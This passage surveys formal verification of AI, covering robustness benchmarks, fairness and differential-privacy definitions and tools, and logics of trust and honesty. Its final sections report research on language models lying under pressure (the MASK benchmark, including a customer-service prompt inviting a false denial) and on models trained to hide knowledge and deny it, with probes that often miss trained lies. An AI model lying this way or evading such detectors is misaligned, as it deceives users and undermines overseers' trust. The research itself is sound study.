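A self-driving car's camera will probably never record exactly the images in its test set, or images that differ from them by one brightness step per pixel. Rain, dusk or a different viewing angle changes an image far more. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances in a competition benchmark that models camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

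Some benchmarks try to describe more realistic input changes by using a second network to generate them. In one, a generator slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the property to prove is that a classifier still labels them correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 instances. A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match real slanted handwriting.

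Dolcetti and colleagues also object that researchers verify models and not the systems around them. The competition's largest benchmark, with almost a third of all instances, is an example. It concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and medical chatbots that must avoid harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The proofs cover only the small network, so they don't help if the language model gives an unusual question the wrong numbers. Counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because the 30 numbers may not correspond to any sentence.

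Robustness proofs have some value beyond the images they cover. If a verifier can prove robustness for 66% of a large random test set, a similar share of new images from the same source should be robust. This is an ordinary statistical estimate, and it fails if the new images come from a different source. It might reassure someone worried about an attacker making invisible changes to an image, but it is little help in judging how the network handles fog.

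The best case for these methods is a small controller with a few numerical inputs, like ACAS Xu. There a proof can cover a whole range of situations instead of the surroundings of chosen examples. One benchmark goes further and covers every state of a system within fixed limits. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and come from standard control tasks. Each marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to prove that

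- no state marked safe breaks the safety rule
- from any state marked safe, the controller's next step leads to another state marked safe

If both are true, then by induction a system that starts in a safe state stays safe forever. Three tools settled all twelve instances, proving six and refuting six. The refutations are also useful because an engineer can retrain the network on the states where it failed.

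Another benchmark tests a controller that should bring a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to rest at a target. The proof uses a second function that behaves like energy. If every step lowers it, the drone must eventually settle. With six inputs and 275 parameters, this is one of the smallest problems in the competition, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. The designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that ordinary tools could handle the calculation. The 68 properties that the tools proved therefore hold for a real drone only to the extent that it flies as that network predicts.

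## Fairness and privacy written as formulas

An AI model that decides on loans resembles the small controllers that network verifiers handle best. It takes a few numbers about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in a job, and returns a yes or a no. Aviation experts could say when ACAS Xu should advise a turn, but there is no agreed rule for when a loan decision is fair, and several of the rules proposed by researchers contradict one another. Privacy once looked just as vague, but most researchers now accept one mathematical definition, differential privacy.

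### Four definitions of a fair decision

Suppose every applicant for a bank loan belongs to group A or group B, and would either repay the loan or default. P(approved | A) is the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group A.

- Demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of each group: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
- Equal error rates means that the bank makes both kinds of mistake equally often in the two groups: P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B), and P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B).
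- Equal precision means that approved applicants are equally likely to repay: P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B).
- Individual fairness means that changing only the group never changes the answer: for every x, f(x, A) = f(x, B).

In the last formula, f is the model and x is everything the bank knows about an applicant except the group. The two error rates are the false positive rate (the share of defaulters the bank approves) and the miss rate (the share of good borrowers it refuses).

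A bank that refuses every loan application satisfies demographic parity, equal error rates and individual fairness. As with the sorting program that returned an empty list, the specification needs a second condition to exclude useless programs. For fairness, this is normally a minimum accuracy.

The group definitions can miss discrimination against individuals. For example, a bank might approve only men who live in the north and women who live in the south. If equal numbers of each sex live in each half of the country, the approval rates are equal, yet every applicant would have received the opposite answer as a member of the other sex. Individual fairness rules this out, but any model that doesn't take the group as an input satisfies it, even one that favours group A through a related input such as the postcode.

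### Why the definitions collide

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 20 of 100 in group B would. The model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups.

In group A, the bank approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers. They make up 80% of its approvals, so it approves 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would default. The false positive rate is 10/50, or 0.20. In group B, the bank approves 16 of the 20 good borrowers. They also make up 80% of its approvals, so it approves 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would default. The false positive rate is 4/80, or 0.05. An applicant who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

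A better algorithm with the same precision and miss rate could not avoid this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these quantities always obey the equation

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

where p is the share of the group that would repay. For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and miss rate are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a bank that never approves a defaulter.

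The bank can still choose which equality to give up:

| What the bank makes equal | Approved in A, B | Precision in A, B | Miss rate in A, B | False positive rate in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 50, 20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.05 |
| Both error rates | 50, 32 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Approvals and precision | 20, 20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.05 |

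If the bank equalizes error rates, half of its loans in group B default. If it equalizes approvals and precision instead, it turns away 34 of the 50 good borrowers in group A. Combining demographic parity with equal error rates is worse still. Group A has more good borrowers, so it will receive more approvals unless good borrowers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, which would make the bank's decisions no better than random selection.

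The conflict became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova's equation shows how both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white ones.

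Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or a no. Applied to loans, their three conditions are:

1. Of the applicants with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% repay, in each group separately. This is called calibration.
2. Good borrowers have the same average score in both groups.
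3. Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. The two groups of 100 show why. Let u be the average score of good borrowers and v that of defaulters. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to the share that repays, so

0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5 in group A

0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2 in group B

The first equation gives v = 1 − u, and the second gives v = (1 − u)/4. Both can be true only if u is 1 and v is 0, so every good borrower must score 1 and every defaulter must score 0. Approximate equality doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that it still requires the groups' repayment rates to be nearly equal or the predictions to be nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a bank whose staff make the predictions.

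Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They also prove that no finite list of criteria that compare group averages can certify fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference. This result is limited because the theorem counts every difference in the data as unfairness. If applicants in group A are two years older on average, a criterion that compares ages will fail, whether or not anyone was treated unfairly. Under further assumptions, adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could go undetected.

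### Checking group fairness with FairSquare

Once somebody has chosen a definition, a machine can sometimes check it. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, built a tool called FairSquare for group definitions. These definitions concern probabilities, so the tool needs a population model, a short program that generates random applicants. (It has the role of D in Wing's notation D, M ⊨ P.)

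One program checked with FairSquare makes hiring decisions using an applicant's college rank and years of work experience, but never ethnicity. In the population model, minority applicants tend to attend colleges that rank five places lower. FairSquare proved that the ratio of minority applicants' chance of being hired to other applicants' chance was below 90%. For a version that gives work experience five times as much weight, it proved that the ratio was above 90%.

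To calculate such a probability, FairSquare treats the applicants whom the program would hire as a region in space, with one dimension for each attribute. It packs the region with boxes and adds up their probabilities, which are easy to compute. The total is a lower limit on the probability of being hired. Packing the rest of the space in the same way gives an upper limit. The tool adds boxes until the two limits are close enough to determine whether the program is fair, or until time runs out.

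The team trained small programs to predict whether someone has a high income, and imagined an employer using them to set salaries. The specification required a woman's chance of a high salary to be more than 85% of a man's. Pairing 13 programs with three population models gave 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them within its time limits, proving the program fair in 21 and unfair in 11. The largest decision tree had only 44 conditions, and the neural networks had at most three inputs and two hidden units.

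FairSquare's verdicts depended on the assumed population. In the simplest population model, all attributes are independent, so a person's sex cannot be inferred from their education or working hours. Every program that FairSquare reached a verdict on was fair for this population. All 11 unfair verdicts came from the two population models with correlated attributes, even though the unfair decision trees did not use the applicant's sex. A supplier who wants a certificate of fairness therefore has an incentive to assume a population for which its program will be judged fair.

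The team also altered two of the programs to favour women. One now reversed low-salary decisions with a probability of 15%. Both programs then passed the group fairness check for every population, and their accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. But the changes violated individual fairness, because a man and a woman with identical records could now get different answers.

A later tool, VeriFair, estimates the probabilities by sampling random applicants. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) acknowledges that VeriFair's guarantee is weaker in theory than FairSquare's, because VeriFair has a tiny chance of giving a wrong answer and FairSquare has none.

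### Checking individual fairness

A verifier can check individual fairness without a population model, because the definition involves no probabilities, but it has to compare two runs of the network over every possible applicant. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses an automatic solver to search for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, and get different answers. It first divides the possible inputs into regions. For each region, it removes the units that are always off there, so the solver has a smaller network to check.

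Fairify was tested on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 units, trained on data about bank marketing, income and credit risk. The solver on its own, with 30 hours per network, settled only one. Fairify settled 19 within half an hour and three more when it had an hour. All 22 violated individual fairness.

A single violation is enough for that verdict, so it is a poor measure of how unfair a network is. Two credit models of almost the same size both failed, but Fairify found violations in 195 of 201 regions for one and in only 2 for the other. Biswas and Rajan give the example of two people who are both 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. A bank will rarely see such applicants, but the formula gives them the same weight as everyone else.

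In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) therefore measure how much of the input space a network treats fairly. Their tool passes ranges of values through the network twice, once for each value of the protected attribute, and splits the ranges when the result is unclear. They tested 32 networks, the largest with 10,000 units, and found violations in all of them. The share of possible inputs that the tool could certify as fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%. These percentages weight every combination of attributes equally. A network certified for 98% of combinations could still discriminate against many real applicants if the other 2% are common in the population.

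The bank could also satisfy the formula much more simply by leaving the group out of the model's input. If f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every x, the group never affects the answer, so deleting it changes no answers. A model trained without the group needs no verification for this property.

Biswas and Rajan also check a stricter version, in which two people still count as similar if their ages differ by up to, say, five years. If this rule applies to every possible applicant, age cannot matter at all, because a 30-year-old in group A must get the same answer as a 35-year-old in group B, who must get the same answer as a 40-year-old in group A, and so on. If every input had such a tolerance, the model would have to give everybody the same answer. A tolerance makes more sense around particular people, as in local robustness.

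*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) takes this local approach. Its tool, ProF, starts from applicants against whom a network discriminates. It computes bounds that cover everyone similar to each applicant, then adjusts the weights until the network provably gives the same answer to each applicant and everyone similar to them. There is no proof for anyone else, but fairness improved on average by 96% across the datasets and 93% across the whole input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier method.

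Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, avoid checking the finished network. They start with tiny random weights, use a verifier to confirm that the untrained network is fair, and train it with updates that provably keep it fair. This approach is promising for larger networks, which are hard to verify. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), for example, presents a tool that could prove a network fair by exploring every path through it, but the number of paths grows too quickly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), auditors of large models usually rely on heuristic searches for unfair cases, which do not certify that a model is fair.

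### Differential privacy

A bank may want to publish statistics about its customers without exposing any individual customer. Removing names is not enough. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that birth date, gender and postal code together identify 87% of people in the United States.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead requires the published result to be partly random. Let M be a program that takes a database and returns a random result. It is ε-differentially private if

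P(M(t) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(t′) is in S)

for every set S of possible results and for all databases t and t′ that differ in one person's data. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so the result would have been almost as likely with different data about that person. Anyone who sees it therefore learns very little about them.

A survey technique from 1965, called randomized response, satisfies the definition. Suppose the bank asks its customers whether they have ever defaulted on a debt. Each customer answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A customer who has defaulted therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and one who has not does so with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of saying no, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

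A yes is weak evidence about the person who gives it. If the bank thought there was a 20% chance that a customer had defaulted, a yes raises that chance to only about 43%. But the bank can still estimate the total number of defaulters quite well. If 200 of 1,000 customers have defaulted, it can expect 150 yeses from them and 200 from the other 800, for a total of 350. To estimate the share who defaulted, the bank doubles the share of yeses and subtracts one half, which here gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The estimate will typically be off by about 27 people.

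The definition is convenient for programmers because privacy losses add up predictably. If the bank asks everyone the same question twice, ε is at most 2 ln 3, which allows a factor of 9. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the results further, unless they go back to the original data.

A program that always returns zero is perfectly private (ε = 0), so usefulness again needs a separate specification. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) uses Lean to prove both privacy and a limit on the expected error for its methods.

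Differential privacy also has variants. One adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula, which allows a program to publish the entire database with probability δ. But the variants are mostly relaxations of one idea, and a program that satisfies the original definition also satisfies the variants, with suitable settings.

### When the noise is wrong

To publish a count privately, a program usually adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The proof that this protects privacy assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this rounding can break the guarantee.

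A computer that keeps only three significant digits can reveal the true count through rounding. If the count is 0 and the noise is 0.0123, it publishes 0.0123. If the count is 1, the same result would require noise of −0.9877, which has four digits. The computer can produce −0.988 or −0.987, giving 0.012 or 0.013, but never 0.0123. Anyone who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the count was 0. The result has a positive probability for one database and zero probability for the other, so no value of ε satisfies the formula. Ordinary computers keep about 16 digits, so the gaps are smaller but still exist.

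De Medeiros and colleagues wrote SampCert to solve this problem. It generates noise using only whole numbers and fractions, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that the noise has exactly the distribution the privacy theorems assume. Amazon Web Services uses these samplers in its differential privacy product. In tests, the verified code ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same method.

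The proof assumes that the operating system supplies truly random bytes. It also assumes the correctness of either 57 lines of C++ or, in Amazon's version, a translation from Lean through Dafny to Python. It does not cover the program's running time, which might reveal something about the noise. The rest of Amazon's database software has no such proof.

Other machine-checked theorems rely on assumptions that real computers don't meet. *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) proves in Lean that its algorithm is private, accurate and fast, but assumes a computer that can draw exact samples from real-valued distributions. The proof therefore doesn't cover an implementation that uses ordinary floating-point noise.

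### Catching programs that break their promise

An auditor can test a program's claimed value of ε without a proof. The auditor runs the program many times on each of two databases that differ in one person's data, and tries to guess from each result which database was the input. If ε is ln 3, the auditor can guess "the first database" at most three times as often when the input was the first database as when it was the second. A measured factor of 9 would show that ε is at least ln 9, about 2.2.

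*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the open-source code of a method for training neural networks privately that appeared to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit established with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not provide the privacy its developers claimed. Like any test, an audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it.

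*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a program's internal steps as well as its results. The tool runs the program on one database and records every noisy value. It then runs the program on the same database with one person's data changed, but reuses the recorded values instead of generating new ones. If a step that should depend only on the noisy values behaves differently in the second run, private data must have leaked into it. For example, a program might cap all incomes at the highest one in the database before averaging them. Removing the person with the highest income changes the cap, so the cap reveals information about that person.

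A study of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations that undermined the stated privacy guarantees. According to the study, most violations in practice come from the way programs use noise, such as underestimating how much one person can change a result, rather than from faults in the noise itself. SampCert's samplers would not prevent such mistakes. Some languages can prove that a whole program is private, but developers rarely use them because they would have to rewrite their software. That may change as AI models do more of the rewriting and proving.

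### Why privacy has an agreed definition and fairness does not

The versions of differential privacy differ in strength, so people who disagree about them are arguing over how much privacy to require. The fairness definitions, by contrast, conflict whenever the groups repay at different rates, and a bank that adopts one has to reject another. The choice also determines who is harmed, since moving from the first policy in the table to the third denies loans to 24 good borrowers in group A. The noise added for privacy mostly inconveniences the people who use the statistic, although an error of 27 people matters far more in a village than in a city.

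Differential privacy also requires less knowledge of the world. Its formula covers all databases, so nobody has to describe the population or know what would have happened otherwise. The fairness definitions based on error rates and precision depend on who would repay a loan, which a bank learns only for the people it lends to. COMPAS's developers had a similar problem, since the available data record arrests, not crimes.

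Researchers probably agreed more easily because the formula covers only a small part of what people mean by privacy. It doesn't address whether the bank should have asked about old debts, whether customers consented, or which employees can read the original records. It also permits harmful conclusions about people who never took part. If the published figures show that taxi drivers often default, a bank may refuse a loan to a taxi driver whose data were not in any database. And the formula doesn't set a value for ε. With ε = 10, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, and the company can still truthfully advertise differential privacy.

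The fairness formulas have similar gaps. They take the data as given, so they can't show whether it was collected ethically or whether past decisions were biased. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) partly addresses the second problem with a tool that looks for small changes to the training labels that would alter the decision about one applicant. This shows whether biased labels could have affected the decision, but a person still has to find out whether the labels were biased.

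The formulas also don't cover what happens after the decision. Chouldechova notes that a high-risk score leads to a harsher penalty in some courts and to extra support in others. The error rates might be identical in both kinds of court, but a false positive harms the defendant only in the first. The formulas also leave out whether a machine should make the decision at all and whether an applicant can appeal to a person, because neither is a property of f.

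### Making the choice explicit

A strong argument for formal definitions of fairness is that a formula makes a choice visible, so that others can contest it. ProPublica and Northpointe could establish exactly what they disagreed about because each had used a definite measure. A loan officer who decides by instinct faces the same trade-offs, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies, but nobody can see how the officer resolves them. Few defenders of formal definitions claim that a formula captures all of fairness, which Chouldechova calls "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

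*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes making the population model public too. A government agency could publish one based on census data, and any organisation that used an algorithm for important decisions would have to measure the algorithm's fairness against it. Suppliers could then no longer choose a population that made their algorithms look fair, and critics could challenge the official model.

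This is a good argument for writing the definition down, but it also matters when the bank does so and who has a say in it. A bank that chooses a definition after seeing its results can probably find one that its model meets. Each of the three policies for the 200 applicants, for example, meets at least one of the four definitions of fairness.

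## Trustworthiness and honesty defined in logic

The formulas for fairness and privacy each cover one property from the engineers' list. Some researchers have tried to define trustworthiness itself, or honesty, which most people would regard as part of it. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) presents a logic in which "Trust" is a symbol with its own rules, so a machine can check any derivation that ends in "Trust".

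### When a coin counts as trustworthy

The logic deals with processes whose outputs vary from run to run, such as a coin toss or an AI classifier. Its main rule has three premises:

- the output should occur with probability a
- in n runs it occurred with frequency f
- |a − f| ≤ ε(n)

From these one can derive Trust for that output of that process. If the difference is larger than ε(n), a matching rule gives UTrust, meaning "untrustworthy". The user of the logic chooses the tolerance ε(n), which may depend on the number of runs. D'Asaro and colleagues use a 95% confidence interval in their examples.

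Suppose we toss a coin 100 times to test whether it is fair, so the expected probability a is 0.5. In about 95% of such tests, a fair coin's frequency of heads falls within 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.098 of 0.5. With 58 heads the difference is 0.08, so the coin is trustworthy. With 62 heads it is 0.12, so the coin is untrustworthy. In their examples, D'Asaro and colleagues instead put the interval around the observed frequency and check whether it contains the expected probability. The two methods agree for 58 and 62 heads but not for 60. With 60 heads, the coin fails the first test because the difference of 0.1 is more than 0.098. It passes the second because the exact interval runs from 0.497 to 0.697, which just includes 0.5.

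More evidence can reverse a verdict. In one example, a die shows a five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval for the probability of a five runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes 1/6, so the die counts as untrustworthy. Another 20 throws produce only three more fives. With 8 fives in 30 throws, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the die now counts as trustworthy.

The rule uses only a program's outputs, so an outsider can apply it to closed-source software. D'Asaro and colleagues imagine a program that shortlists job applicants. If women make up half the reference population, 3 women in a sample of 10 is within the tolerance, but 7 in 30 is not. If women make up 70%, 3 in 10 fails too. As with FairSquare, the result depends on the choice of reference population.

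The rule's biggest weakness is that it treats a process as trustworthy when there is too little evidence against it. By the exact interval, a coin with two heads is still trustworthy after five tosses and becomes untrustworthy only at the sixth. Large samples cause the opposite problem. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time will usually pass a test of 100 tosses and almost always fail one of 10,000, even if nobody cares about a bias that small. A fixed tolerance would avoid this. The rule also ignores the order of the outputs, so a machine that strictly alternates between heads and tails passes even though every toss is predictable.

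The rule is neither sound nor complete as a validator, because a biased coin can pass and a fair one fails about one time in twenty. The test is standard statistics. The logic adds rules for combining processes, such as two dice, and a derivation that lists every assumption behind the verdict. This is useful for auditing, but "trustworthy" here means only that the data have not yet contradicted a stated expectation.

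### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define three properties and prove that no system can have all of them. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

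Suppose people ask a system A whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G's own text, much like the program D that deleted files whenever a validator approved it. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. By the same reasoning as for D, if A is safe, it never answers "yes" for G, so G stops.

The new step is to use trust in the system as a premise in a human's proof. Anyone who trusts A accepts that A is safe, and can prove from this that G always stops. People can then solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI. This simple version of the proof assumes that A always finishes and uses no randomness. In the full proof, G instead receives a supposed record of A's run and checks that it is valid. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks, and for a weaker kind of safety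 that requires only accurate probabilities.

The proof is correct, but its definitions of safety and trust only loosely match the ordinary meanings. A system that answers "don't know" to everything is safe in this sense, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison. The property is closer to soundness than to the usual meaning of safety. Panigrahy and Sharan treat trust as an attitude, as philosophers do, and note that people may trust an unsafe system or distrust a safe one. But trust as they define it requires only accepting a premise.

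The definition of AGI is the most problematic, because a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. People would fail it too. Suppose somebody asks Alice, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" Whether she answers yes or no, her answer is false, so if she never says anything false she has to stay silent. Bob, who trusts her, can then prove that the correct answer is yes. Alice can't truthfully give that answer, but this hardly shows that she is less intelligent than Bob. A second AI system could likewise solve the problem that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from all AI, and that the theorem may not apply to practical interpretations of safety and trust. The theorem is best read as a limit on what a sound system can assert about itself.

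### Saying one thing and knowing another

Both of these definitions concern only outputs. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, thinks this is not enough for AI. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes behavioural properties, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern what the system knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide. For example, whether a car stops at a red light is a behavioural property. If it fails to stop, whether it knew the rule and chose to break it is a cognitive one.

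He defines dishonesty with a short formula. An agent x is dishonest if, for some proposition p,

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The agent asserts p although it knows that p is false. "Knows" has an unusual meaning here, because it requires only that the agent's store of knowledge represents something as true. An agent that wrongly takes the Earth to be flat, and tells people that it is round, is dishonest by this formula even though its statement is true. That seems right, since honesty concerns the relation between a speaker's words and beliefs.

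Under this formula, a single output isn't enough to establish that an agent is dishonest. If two agents both output "the Earth is flat", but one has that statement in its knowledge base and the other has its opposite, only the second is dishonest. An inspector would have to check what the agent knows, but a language model has no list of propositions to consult. What it has learned about the shape of the Earth is spread over billions of weights, which it also uses for everything else.

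Sifakis therefore proposes agents with an explicit knowledge base that holds their goals, the norms that apply to them and what they know about the world. He accepts that an inspector could see a norm there without being sure that the agent would obey it. Somebody would also have to show that the agent's decisions depend on the knowledge base, because inspecting it would be pointless if the agent relied on a neural network instead.

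His other distinction, between technical and non-technical systems, explains much of the pattern in earlier cases. In a technical system, such as a chess program or a controller that turns a distance into a speed, a mathematical formula can define which outputs are correct for a given input. In a non-technical system, such as a chatbot, somebody has to interpret the words. Sifakis contrasts checking whether a temperature is below 24 degrees with checking whether Paris is the capital of France. The Paris example supports the distinction only weakly, because a program with a table of capitals could check a one-word answer, and he concedes that outside sources can settle factual questions. Checking is harder when an answer has to be fair or appropriate and competent judges disagree.

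The formula also covers only part of honesty. A car dealer can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that no customer has complained, without mentioning that the car is the first of its kind to be sold, but the formula does not classify this as dishonest. Unless "says" means sincere assertion, the formula does classify an actor who speaks false lines on stage as dishonest, even though the actor deceives no one.

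### Asking the same question with and without pressure

Honesty tests for language models replace the missing knowledge base with an interview. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. The test has three steps:

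1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the answer is yes or no, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reduces each reply to a definite value, such as "yes" or "11.4%", and an ordinary program compares the values.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reproduces one of the prompts. The model plays a customer service representative for Apple who has to maintain the company's positive image. A customer asks whether outside investigations have linked Apple to forced labour, and insists on a yes or no answer. If the model answers no here and yes to the neutral questions, it has lied. This test doesn't depend on the true answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is honest but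 inaccurate.

The benchmark has 1,500 such examples, all with human-written prompts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including requests to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics and continue a draft that contains false statements.

In early 2025 Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the rank correlations were 0.87 and −0.60).

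Some newer models do much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own measurements, the honesty rate was 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only about 45% for Code World Model and several comparable models. But Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

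Such percentages are hard to compare because testers treat evasive answers differently. The score for Code World Model is the share of honest answers, so evasions lower it. Ren and colleagues' main score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions count the same as honest answers, and a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed comparing only honest answers with lies. The team replied that an appendix to the paper has a version of the score that leaves out cases where the model has no clear belief but still counts evasions.

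Ren and colleagues checked their validator against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and its verdicts agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, after its answers, to step out of its role and state whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the validator's verdicts 83.6% of the time. A confession is reasonable evidence of a lie, but a denial is much weaker evidence of honesty. An error rate of around 14% matters little when models lie in 27% to 63% of cases, but it could matter a great deal for a model that lies in 5%, unless newer judges make fewer mistakes.

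It is also uncertain how far the scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play impostors in a game of deception and found no significant link between their success and MASK scores. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, and winning such a game takes skill at lying as well as willingness to lie.

A more basic limit of MASK is that it compares a model's outputs with its other outputs. It would detect a model that lied only under pressure, because the model would contradict itself. But if a model gave the same false answer to the neutral questions, its lie would look like an honest mistake.

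### Reading a model's activations

If a model lies consistently across conversations, the lie might still be detectable inside the model. When a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a score for how likely it is that the model is lying. The simplest probes multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results.

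Training a probe requires replies already labelled as honest or as lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one labelling method, from a dataset called Liars' Bench. A model receives an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks it whether a statement is true. The reply counts as a lie if the instruction was to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when moved from one type of lie to another.

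Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this problem in *Did you lie?* by training 13 models to hide something. One kind behaves as though the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but if the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about this. In its reasoning, which the user would not normally see, it writes that it knows the answer and should deny it.

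The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies judged honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
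| Unrelated questions | The model's leaning towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models, detection of instructed lies improved with the capability of the model under test. Two of the three detectors performed close to chance on trained lies. A language model judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had used that reasoning to select the lies.

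In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: clear information earlier in the conversation, the answer the model gives once the pressure is removed, and training that the model could hardly have mastered without the belief.

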